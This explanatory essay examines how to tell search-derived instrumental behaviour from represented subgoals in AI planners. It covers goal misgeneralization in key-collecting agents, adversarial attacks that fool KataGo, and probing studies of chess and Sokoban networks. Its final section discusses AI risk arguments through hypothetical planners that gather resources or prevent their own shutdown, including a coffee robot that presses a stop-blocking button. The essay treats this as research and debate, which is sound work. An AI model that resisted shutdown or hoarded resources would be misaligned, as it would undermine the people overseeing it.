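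Wan and colleagues suspect that MuZero failed partly because it updates its value estimates only for situations it visits, which left its estimates for distant places unchanged. These outdated estimates are closer to a represented subgoal, because they can keep steering a search towards the old goal. DreamerV2's wrong reward predictions are false beliefs that a planner with no subgoals could also have. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) points out that the test measures only whether new information carries over to places the agent hasn't recently visited. An experimenter should therefore inspect the model's predictions, as Wan and colleagues did, before drawing conclusions from the agent's behaviour.

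### A protocol for planners

These methods suggest four changes to a planner's task. The table applies them to the robot in the corridor, with the key to its left and the locked door to its right. The robot with a represented subgoal gets ten points for having the key.

| Change | Robot with search-derived behaviour | Robot with a represented subgoal |
|---|---|---|
| Devalue the resource: unlock the door and update the model | Goes straight to cell 4 | Fetches the key first |
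| Satisfy the objective: put the robot in cell 4 | Stays there | Goes back for the key, if the points outweigh leaving |
| Shorten the horizon to four steps | Has no reason to prefer left | Still goes left |
| Change the model: remove the key's effect on the door | Has no reason to prefer left, although the key still works | Still goes left |

A four-step horizon works because the key is only two steps away, while the full route takes five. In the last row, the real door and key stay the same, but the robot's model of them is wrong. Search-derived behaviour follows the model even then, so a robot that stops fetching a key that is still useful gives especially clear evidence that its behaviour comes from search. Engines that give up material when winning have, in effect, already undergone the second change.

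The experimenter should record the robot's first move after each change, how many decisions pass before the behaviour stops, and how long a detour the robot will take to get the resource. The length of the detour matters because a represented subgoal can be weak. A robot that assigns ten points to getting the key may still choose a larger reward elsewhere, and it will then look as if it never had the subgoal.

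Collecting the resource must also take time or reduce reward. Otherwise, a planner without any subgoal may pick up an unnecessary key, because its plans with and without the key score the same. A small penalty per step breaks the tie. Including a second resource for comparison also helps. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* compared how much mice pressed a lever after filling up on either the flavour they had earned by pressing or a different one. Similarly, one could make one of two resources useless to a planner and check that the planner stops gathering only that one.

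If the behaviour persists, the next step is to move the resource, such as a key. A robot that has stored a sequence of movements will go to the key's old location, while one that has stored the aim of having the key will go to its new one. Maze researchers similarly distinguish rats that have learned to make a particular turn from rats that have learned to head for a place, as *Place vs. Response Learning* explains.

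Learning has to stay off during the test, apart from the update to the world model, which makes the protocol informative for programs like AlphaZero. Suppose we gave AlphaZero the rules of a chess variant in which a player wins by losing all their pieces, but kept its old network. A Monte Carlo program with random playouts would start giving pieces away once its simulations showed that this wins. AlphaZero would probably keep guarding its queen whenever the end of the game was too far ahead for its search to reach, because the network would still score positions by the old rules. The experiments with chess variants described earlier don't test this, because the researchers trained a new network for each variant.

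*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes two versions of a devaluation test. The experimenter either sets the reward to zero in a separate phase without saying so, or tells the agent that the outcome is now worthless. An agent might adapt in only one version, which would indicate what kind of information affects its choices.

### Three chests and ten keys

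The best-known experiment of this kind used agents that don't search. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to move through mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up one key, but keys earned nothing by themselves. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so almost any key was worth having, and the ratio was reversed in the test.

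With *k* keys and *c* chests, an agent can open at most min(*k*, *c*) chests. With ten chests and three keys, each key is worth one chest. With three chests and ten keys, the first three keys are worth one chest each and the other seven are worth nothing. Suppose every trip to the next key or chest takes four steps and the discount factor is 0.99.

| Plan | Steps at which the chests open | Discounted reward |
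|---|---|---|
| Fetch a key, open a chest, repeat | 8, 16, 24 | 2.56 |
| Fetch three keys, then open three chests | 16, 20, 24 | 2.46 |
| Fetch ten keys, then open three chests | 44, 48, 52 | 1.85 |

A planner that searches far enough will choose the first plan and ignore seven keys. It might still finish with more than three keys, because agents in this maze pick up any key they walk over, so the test should count only the keys it makes a detour for. Without discounting, all three plans are worth 3, so a planner without any subgoal might collect all ten keys.

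The trained agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. They sometimes got stuck trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many they were carrying. Langosco and colleagues say the agents learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The attempts to reach the pictures support this, because a stored route through the maze wouldn't lead there.

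*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) repeats the experiment with exactly three keys and ten chests in most training mazes, and ten keys and three chests in the test. With ordinary training, agents kept putting keys first until about 10% of the training mazes had more keys than chests. The paper also tests methods that train more on the mazes where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. The best of these methods worked even when only one training maze in 100,000 had more keys than chests, but it needed an exact calculation of the best possible score. It did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate that score from experience.

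These results show how a learned preference for a resource appears in behaviour, and how easily training can produce one when the resource is always scarce. They don't show that a search-based planner would over-collect, but a planner could acquire the same preference by using such a network to score the positions where its search stops.

A planner's behaviour would depend on which part of the network it used. In CoinRun, a game with a coin at the end of the level, Langosco and colleagues compared an agent's moves with its value estimates. The estimates were highest beside the end wall, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent walked through it in all 114 cases and kept going right. The part that chose moves and the part that estimated value had learned different things, so a test of behaviour alone would have missed one of them.

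### Go programs that misjudge their own safety

Go provides evidence about a planner that does search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program purely to beat KataGo. The program gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It otherwise plays poorly enough to lose to human amateurs.

KataGo usually rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of these games, and often recognises the danger only one move before the capture. Its world model isn't at fault, because it has the exact rules of Go. The error is in its network, which judges the ring to be safe. With no search, KataGo lost all 1,048 games in one test. Search helped surprisingly little:

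| Program | Simulations per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo (2022) | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo after training on ring positions (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against new attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The last three rows come from *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), which tested three defences. Each defence worked against the original attacker almost every time, but a newly trained attacker found another version of the ring, usually with far less computation than the defence had needed. KataGo's developer had suggested that its type of network learns to judge a group of stones from local patterns, which fail on large rings. The third defence replaced that type with a vision transformer, and the weakness remained.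 Tseng and colleagues think a likely remaining cause is training by self-play, where a program rarely faces an opponent that tests how it judges whether a group is safe.

Search probably fails to correct the error because it depends on the same network. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search runs few simulations on the moves that capture it, and may still score those lines as wins for KataGo. A search that checked every line to the end would find the capture.

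So a strong planner can protect its stones largely because of stored judgements about danger. These judgements are forecasts about winning, so they don't show that KataGo has its stones' safety as a final goal. But the forecast here persists even though it is wrong, as we expected a represented subgoal to do. Someone who saw KataGo defend ordinary groups well might wrongly conclude that its search was working out the danger afresh each time.

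### A causal test and a measure of goal-directedness

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea behind devaluation into a formal procedure. It defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Its example is a mouse on ice with a square on each side. The mouse chooses a side and reaches it with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips to the other side. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9.

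Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If the cheese moves so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns this, the mouse should change its choice. It should also do so if the ice changes so that it usually slips. The mouse therefore responds to facts about both its position and the cheese. To find out which of the two it values for itself, the experimenter proceeds as follows:

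1. Change how one variable works, let the system learn about the change, and record whether its policy changes.
2. Cut that variable's effects on everything that follows from it, and repeat the first step. If the policy still responds, the system may value the variable for itself.
3. Cut the effects of the system's own decision, and repeat again. The response should now disappear, because no choice makes a difference.

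For the mouse, the second step is to hand out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. If the experimenter then makes the ice more slippery, a mouse that wants only cheese has no reason to change its choice, but one that wants to be on the right will change it. In the maze, the experimenter would make the keys useless and then change how the planner obtains them. If the planner adapts to keep getting keys, then keys are among its objectives.

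Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure identifies decisions and objectives correctly under certain assumptions, including that the agent always chooses optimally and never switches between equally good policies without a reason. Real planners often violate both assumptions.

The procedure's result also depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. A finished network with fixed weights can't adapt to a change in how the world works, so by itself it generally isn't an agent under this definition, though it may be one if we include its training. If we retrained one of the key-collecting networks in mazes where keys do nothing, it would presumably learn to ignore them, and the procedure would classify keys as merely instrumental. Yet the finished network goes on collecting keys it can't use. To test for a represented subgoal, we therefore have to keep the network fixed and change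 only the world model it works with.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how well a goal predicts what a system does. For a policy π and a goal *U*, their measure in a Markov decision process is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\left(\log \pi_{\beta}(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{n_t}\right)\right]$$

Here *a<sub>t</sub>* is the action at step *t*, *s<sub>t</sub>* is the state and *n<sub>t</sub>* is the number of available actions. The policy π<sub>β</sub> belongs to an imaginary agent that pursues *U* with competence β, which ranges from random choice at zero to perfect choice at infinity. The formula's value is the prediction score for the β that best predicts the real system, minus the score of a random guess.

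Suppose a mouse can see where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction has an average log probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, against −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

This measure can't separate a means from an end if the system affects the end only through the means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, in this case, the score for the means is at least as high as the score for the end. Suppose a robot's only choice is whether to charge its battery, it charges 80% of the time, and charging raises the chance of a delivery from 50% to 90%. It scores 0.19 for both charging and delivering. These choices don't show whether the robot would still charge after the deliveries ended.

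The measure can also suggest a goal that is too narrow. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area from one square to four. The optimal policy went to the nearest of these squares, so it looked strongly directed at the nearest ones, although the others would have done just as well. They suggest that changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, could help tell true goals from spurious ones.

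### Rules that copy search

Every test above compares search with a particular stored rule, and a better rule can pass. "Collect every key" fails when there are three chests and ten keys, but "collect keys until you have one for each chest" gives the same result as search. If the experimenter then makes the keys useless, this rule fails too, unless it has an exception for that case. Adding another exception lets the rule pass each new test. A task with ten features that the experimenter can switch on or off has 1,024 versions, few enough for even a small network to store the right response to each.

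Testing more varied situations makes such a rule longer and therefore less plausible, but a finite set of tests can't exclude it. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* draws a similar conclusion about devaluation, because simple tasks have many possible solutions.

Shortening the search doesn't reliably separate the two accounts, even though a stored rule shouldn't depend on the number of simulations. KataGo's network, like AlphaZero's, learns to predict the moves that its search would choose, and even without search it can compete with top professionals. In many positions, KataGo will therefore choose the same move with one simulation as with thousands. That agreement could come from a subgoal stored in the network, a large collection of good moves, or some procedure for looking ahead.

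## What can be found inside the network

Researchers can't determine from behaviour alone why a network chooses its moves, so they have begun to look inside networks, mostly in chess programs and in agents that solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

### Probes, interventions and removing search

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next. A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict some concept from these numbers. The usual kind is linear:

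$$\hat{c} = w \cdot z + b$$

Here *z* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant and *ĉ* is the predicted value of the concept, such as the number of keys an agent holds. If the probe predicts well on new positions, the layer contains the information in an easily readable form. But the probe may have computed the answer itself, so researchers also train probes on the raw input or on a network with random weights for comparison.

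Even if a probe reads information perfectly, the network may not use it. Suppose a network for the maze with keys and chests has one activation equal to the number of keys held and another equal to the number of chests within reach. If its value estimate copies the second activation, a probe can read the number of keys exactly from the first, but changing that activation would never change a decision.

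To test whether information inside the network affects its output, researchers change some activations while it runs and record the result. This can show cause and effect, although a large edit may create a state that no real position would produce. A common control is an edit of the same size in a random direction.

A simpler test is to remove the search and have the network choose moves by itself. Any instrumental behaviour that remains must come from the network's weights, but the test doesn't show how the weights encode it.

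In the maze, a network might record how many keys the agent holds, and it might also mark "pick up the key in the corner" as a later step on the current route. Neither finding shows that the network values keys for their own sake. If it did, its value estimate would rise with each extra key even when no closed chests were left.

### Material in AlphaZero's network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in a network that learned only from games against itself. They took concepts such as mobility and king safety from the hand-written evaluation function of Stockfish 8, and added 116 of their own. For each concept, they trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, at each of the network's 20 layers and at many stages of its training. A penalty kept most of the weights in each probe at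 zero, so a probe couldn't succeed by combining all 16,384 activations in a layer.

An accuracy of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means a prediction no better than always guessing the average. Accuracy in predicting Stockfish's total score exceeded 0.75 after ten layers, once the network had completed 64,000 of its million training steps.

The results for material show why the comparison with the raw input matters. A probe can count one side's pieces from the input alone, so finding that count inside the network is little evidence that the network learned it. Probes could read the difference between the two sides' counts only after the network had been trained, and they read it better in deeper layers. They read Stockfish's material score, which also accounts for the position, best in an early layer and much less well in later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later layers either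 discard this information after using it or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

They also predicted the network's estimate of the result from piece counts, using the tanh formula that Tomašev and colleagues had fitted to finished games. After about 128,000 training steps, the formula's weights were close to the textbook piece values. In a second model with broader concepts, material began to predict the estimate at 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000. AlphaZero's search uses this estimate, so these results connect material more closely to its decisions. But a network that estimated the result by working out the coming exchanges would also tend to favour the side with more pieces.

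The probes' mistakes suggest that AlphaZero's network encodes something about the next move as well as the present position. In 12 of the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was most wrong, it rated White's chances much higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such captures because its search will find them, while AlphaZero's network has to anticipate some of them itself.

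McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation, not causation. Intervening on the board is difficult because chess concepts are entangled. For example, if a queen is shielding its king, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. A list of human concepts may also miss whatever the network uses instead. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero without human labels and selected those that were rare in human play but learnable by another AI agent.

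There is good evidence that AlphaZero's network encodes the balance of material, and its estimates follow that balance. We don't yet know whether the encoded balance produces the estimates. Finding out would require changing the encoded balance and rerunning the search.

### What remains without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) compared AlphaZero and Lc0 with and without their tree search. They also trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to play chess without search. They rated these programs in a tournament that included a few others, so the ratings can't be compared with ratings from elsewhere.

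| Program | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, move probabilities only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value estimates only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Lc0, move probabilities only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Lc0, value estimates only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Lc0, 400 simulations per move | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer without search | 2299 | 95.4% |

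With search, AlphaZero is rated 478 points higher than its value estimates alone, which means it should score about 94% against them. The networks still play well without search. In fast games against people on the website Lichess, the transformer alone reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level.

The transformer learned from 15.3 billion move values, which Stockfish 16 produced by searching each move for 0.05 seconds. Memorization can't explain the transformer's strength, because nearly every new game soon reaches positions that were not in its training data, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were. Training stored an approximation of the search results in the network's weights. A network that guards its queen without searching may therefore be reproducing what an earlier search found.

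This doesn't show that the transformer has a subgoal of keeping its queen. It was trained on chances of winning, with no separate score for material. Those values still reflected some human advice, because they came from Stockfish 16, whose own network had learned from an earlier version that used human rules of thumb.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network that, without tree search, advances a pawn to trap an enemy rook. It is hard to tell how the network chose this move. It might have recognised a familiar pattern, or its weights might favour positions in which the opponent loses a rook. It might also have looked ahead between reading the board and choosing the move, in which case removing the tree search did not remove all the search.

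### Future moves in Lc0's network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested for this kind of look-ahead in the part of Lc0 that proposes moves. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can check which squares affect its choice of move.

The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved but a weaker version didn't. In one of these puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives mate on h4. A network that looks ahead should use information about h4 when it chooses the knight move.

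For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the board, such as adding a piece, that greatly affected Lc0's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Lc0 on the original puzzle while replacing one square's activations with those from the changed board. They measured the effect in log odds, which for a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

In layer 10, replacing the activations of the square where White's second move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most sensitive of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the first move's landing square and the square that differed between the boards, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

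In each run, Lc0 uses about 1.5 million numbers called attention weights to move information between squares. One of these weights often carries information from the square where White's second move lands back to the square where the first move lands. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the other 4,095 weights in its group, called an attention head, had a much smaller effect.

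A probe predicted White's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. Together with the interventions, this is strong evidence that the network encodes a future move and uses it to choose the current one.

The evidence applies to puzzles selected to require look-ahead. In 83% of them, compared with 47% before the selection, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles.

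Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares several lines, as a search would. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that it considers alternatives and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke a newer Lc0 network's computation into features, patterns that often have a recognisable meaning. The 100 most influential features for each of the network's two highest-rated moves overlapped by only about 7% on average, so the network seems to assess rival moves largely in parallel.

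The rook's move to h4 is a plan step, in the terms used earlier. It affects the choice of the knight move because it gives mate in this position. The experiment gives no evidence that Lc0 would favour moving a rook to h4 in another game.

### Safe moves that displace winning ones

Look-ahead inside the network doesn't always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines which move the same Lc0 network would choose if its later layers added nothing. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer, but the network ended up choosing a different one.

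Repeating the look-ahead tests on 8,648 puzzles that the network failed to solve gave results similar to those for solved puzzles, so the look-ahead still seemed to be working. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead of the correct one.

To measure how strongly each layer favours safety, Sandmann and colleagues used terms from Stockfish 8, such as king safety. For each term, they calculated

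$$\Delta c = \sum_m \pi(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

where π(*m*) is the probability that the layer gives to move *m*, and Δ*c<sub>m</sub>* is how much the move changes the term. If a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30% to a move that reduces it by 10, the result is 14 − 3 = 11. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while later layers increasingly favoured protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

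Sandmann and colleagues then edited the activations in layer 13 so that the opponent's threats influenced the network less. This recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 that it had previously missed and missed 129 that it had previously solved. Edits in random directions helped much less.

This is close to what we would expect if the network had a safety subgoal that sometimes worked against winning. But the direction of the edit came from calculating which change in the activations would make the network choose fewer moves that reduce threats, and such a direction exists whether or not any part of the network represents safety. Most of the puzzles also required a sacrifice, so almost any push towards riskier moves might have helped.

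In 97.0% of these puzzles, the part of the network that estimates value gave a higher estimate after the correct move than after the safe move the network chose. The part that chooses moves learned to imitate Lc0's search, which often plays quiet moves in ordinary games. So a habit of proposing safe moves would explain the results just as well as an aim of being safe. Networks can learn narrow habits of this kind. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes earlier work by Litman on a small chess network in which an attention head suppresses aimless knight moves.

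Restoring the search also weakens the preference for safe moves. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Lc0's training data, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. The full program also found the missed solutions when it had enough simulations, although the network's preference slowed it down.

Lin and colleagues edited a more specific feature. In one position, White could checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and gave 35.8% to a less forceful pawn capture. Switching off the feature that marked White's own pawn on g2 raised the probability of the mating move to 90.6%. Removing the pawn itself from the board had nearly the same effect, raising the probability to 91.7%.

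The pawn on g2 has nothing to do with the mate. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gave too much weight to its own defence. But this is a single position, and a feature that records the pawn's presence doesn't show a preference for keeping it.

### Plans in Sokoban agents

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned to play without being given a world model or a search procedure. Its network runs three rounds of computation before each action and carries its activations from each round to the next.

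Bush and colleagues trained a probe to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if ever. The probe could read only the 32 activations for that square in one layer. It did far better than a probe that read the board, and the predicted directions usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. When the agent had to stand still for five steps before acting, which gave it 15 more rounds of computation, the routes became better predictions of its later actions.

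Bush and colleagues then edited these routes. They designed 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short route. They added the activation pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the required direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route.

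| Layer edited | Walking route changed | Same, with random patterns | Box route changed | Same, with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns sometimes diverted the agent too, with widely varying success, but the real patterns diverted it much more often in every layer. The agent therefore forms a plan and acts on it, and researchers can redirect it by editing the plan.

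Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a more direct way to read the plan in an agent of the same type. The network has 96 channels, each with one activation per square. In 59 of them, a high activation on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels had carried over from the previous step cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

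Edits to these channels also controlled behaviour better than edits based on probes. Editing the channels that track boxes changed the agent's next action as intended in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for probes. For the channels that track the agent, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had given some weight to activations that correlated with the plan but had no causal effect.

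The network builds plans by extending routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, a few squares at a time. When a route meets an obstacle, negative activations spread back along the route and erase it. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

The backward routes resemble the goals that the General Problem Solver set up, because each one identifies a place the box must reach before the target. But they exist only because they lead to a target in the current level. Bush and colleagues also give examples of the agent changing its plan when walls appear or disappear. Editing these plan steps redirects the agent but does not reveal any lasting preference for the squares along the way.

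Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activations to an internal value function, because targets strengthen a route and obstacles weaken it. Yet the activations leave out the part of the training reward that penalises the agent 0.1 points for every step, since longer routes don't have weaker activations. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the two ends of a short route meet sooner, and that route then suppresses the others. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Saving steps is useful behaviour, but the agent's preference for it is built into how its search runs. The agent neither stores an aim of saving steps nor calculates the penalty for each step.

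### An experiment that would identify a represented subgoal

If a system represents a subgoal, researchers should be able to switch that subgoal on in new situations and have the system find its own way there. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) came close to showing this in networks that don't search. The networks had learned to predict the actions of expert agents that visited coloured places in a certain order. A probe could read which place an agent was heading for, although the training data never stated it.

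Kobayashi and colleagues then trained a separate edit for each place. Switching the edits on one after another led the network through longer sequences in new orders, with a high success rate. Probes could read the current destination from the middle layers to the last, but edits worked best in the middle, so the most readable layer isn't necessarily the one that controls behaviour. But the coloured places were part of the task itself, and some of the guidance may have come from training the edits to produce the right behaviour.

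For a search-based planner, the maze with keys and chests would be a suitable test. The planner would have the exact rules and a tree search, and a value network would score the positions where the search stops. Training would use mazes in which keys are scarce, and each step would carry a small cost, as in the behavioural tests. The experiment would then have five steps:

1. Freeze the network and find the pattern of activations that tracks how many keys the agent holds.
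2. Put the planner in mazes with more keys than chests, and count its detours for keys it can't use. A probe should confirm that the network registers how many chests are still closed, because otherwise a detour might come from a mistaken belief.
3. Remove the key pattern from every position the search scores, and count the detours again. As controls, remove a random pattern of the same size and the pattern for some other object.
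4. Add the key pattern to positions where the agent holds a worthless object, such as a stone. If the planner now makes detours for stones, including from new starting points, the pattern gives value to whatever it marks and doesn't just trigger a fixed movement.
5. Let the search follow every line to the end of the game. Detours that come from the value network should stop, because real outcomes have replaced its estimates.

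*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used a similar design for its behavioural evaluation. A language model had to reach a goal in a grid containing a key that opened nothing. It succeeded in 71.4% of cases, less often than in grids without the key. Like the trained agents in the maze, it wasn't a search-based planner.

The interventions are needed because networks that encode keys equally well can use that information differently. Suppose three value networks all encode the number of keys held, *k*, and the number of closed chests, *c*, but calculate their estimates differently. The table shows how much each estimate rises when an edit adds one key.

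| Value estimate | From one key to two, with three chests | From four keys to five, with three chests |
|---|---|---|
| *c* | 0 | 0 |
| min(*k*, *c*) | +1 | 0 |
| min(*k*, *c*) + 0.5*k* | +1.5 | +0.5 |

A probe would find a representation of the keys in all three networks. The network that calculates min(*k*, *c*) already gives its planner an explicit subgoal, as defined earlier, because it assigns a higher value to getting a key before the search has found a way to use it. But further keys add no value once there are enough for the chests. Only the network with the extra 0.5*k* assigns keys value beyond their use in opening chests.

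The same experiment would work for material in AlphaZero, using won endgames instead of mazes with too many keys. McGrath and colleagues did something like the first step. The later steps would show whether editing the balance of material changes which move the search chooses, and whether it still does when the extra piece can't affect the result.

A negative result would be harder to interpret, because a network may store the same information in several places. In Lin and colleagues' mating position, White's queen needed the support of a bishop. Blocking the bishop's information from reaching three features that carried it lowered the probability of the mating move only from 28.8% to 23.4%. A stronger edit to the same features reduced it to 0.7%, but stronger edits are more likely to disrupt the network in other ways too.

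## What the answer means for arguments about AI risk

A planner might be unsafe to deploy even if researchers searched its network thoroughly with the methods just described and found no pattern that gives value to power or survival. The coffee robot contains no such pattern, but it still presses the button. How much this matters depends on whether people will build planners that control more than a coffee errand, and on what those planners' best plans would do to people.

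### The argument in five steps

The case for worrying about search-derived behaviour runs roughly as follows:

1. Some of the tasks people want AI to do, such as running a company or developing a cancer treatment, take many steps in a world full of surprises. A system can do them well only by searching over long futures, or by some method that works equally well.
2. A world model good enough for those tasks will cover money, computers, people and the system's own chances of staying in operation.
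3. A search over such a model will often choose plans that gather resources or prevent shutdown, even if the system has no represented subgoal of doing either.
4. Some of those plans harm people, and the search rejects them only if the harm lowers their score.
5. So the absence of a stored drive for power is little reassurance.

Of the argument's steps, the claim about what search chooses has the most support. Murphy's program paused Tetris and Holtman's simulated factory lobbied against its stop button, though neither had a subgoal of doing so. How often such behaviour occurs depends on the four conditions for the coffee robot. The argument's first two steps are easier to dispute because they are predictions about technology. Whether the fourth step holds depends on the task, since a system can protect itself harmlessly, for example by keeping a spare battery.

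The conclusion is only that one kind of evidence for safety is weak, so it holds as long as the planner chooses harmful plans of this sort in some realistic cases. An argument that AI will take over the world needs much more, and Thorstad mostly objects to those further steps.

Some other worries do depend on a stored drive, such as the worry that an AI system would keep hoarding resources after people gave it a new, harmless objective. The agents that collected useless keys behaved this way because training had made keys valuable to them. A planner without explicit subgoals would recompute its plan from the new objective and stop hoarding, so its behaviour is easier to correct in this respect.

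Instrumental behaviour can also start without warning. A coffee robot with no button behaves harmlessly in every test. If someone then installs a button, or the robot's world model comes to include the lock on the kitchen door, the robot may use it in its next decision. Researchers could have found a stored drive beforehand, but this robot doesn't have one.

### Wanting in the behaviourist sense

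Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defends the link between long tasks and goal-directed behaviour in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He proposes that an AI system "wants" an outcome in the behaviourist sense if it brings it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. This definition doesn't depend on how the system works internally. People don't usually say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples.

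Soares argues that this kind of wanting and the ability to do long tasks are more or less the same thing. Suppose a project has 50 steps, each with a 5% chance of an unforeseen obstacle. A system that can only follow its original plan finishes about 8% of the time. One that gets around 95% of the obstacles and then returns to the same target finishes about 88% of the time. Soares adds that people who try to shut such a system down are another obstacle. He also argues that its target may differ from the one its developers trained it towards, just as humans invented birth control even though evolution had favoured those with many descendants.

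Soares accepts that a chess engine wants checkmate under this definition. Such a broad definition suits an argument about behaviour, but it also covers systems that hardly anyone fears.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made this point in reply. A system can be good at answering "Which action would maximise X?" without wanting X in the sense that matters for risk, because it might answer the same question about Y just as well. Language models already find ways around obstacles to whatever goal a user types in, and the user can change the goal by typing something else. Arguments about AI risk need the system to have a goal that people can't control or can't test for. Christiano thought Soares had switched between the two senses of wanting.

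Both positions apply to the coffee robot. Between errands, anyone can change its objective from coffee to tea, so it is as controllable as Christiano's question-answerer. During an errand, as explained earlier, it may have a reason to prevent the change. A question-answerer doesn't act, but its answer can lead to the same problem. If asked which action would make coffee most likely, it should name the button, and a person or program that follows the advice will press it. If that locks the user out, they can't fix the problem by typing a new question.

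Soares has argued elsewhere that asking for the whole plan in advance doesn't avoid this. A chess adviser can't list the right reply to every possible sequence of moves before the game starts, and a programme of experiments has the same problem. If each experiment has ten possible results, six in a row can turn out in a million different ways. Someone therefore has to keep consulting the system as results come in.

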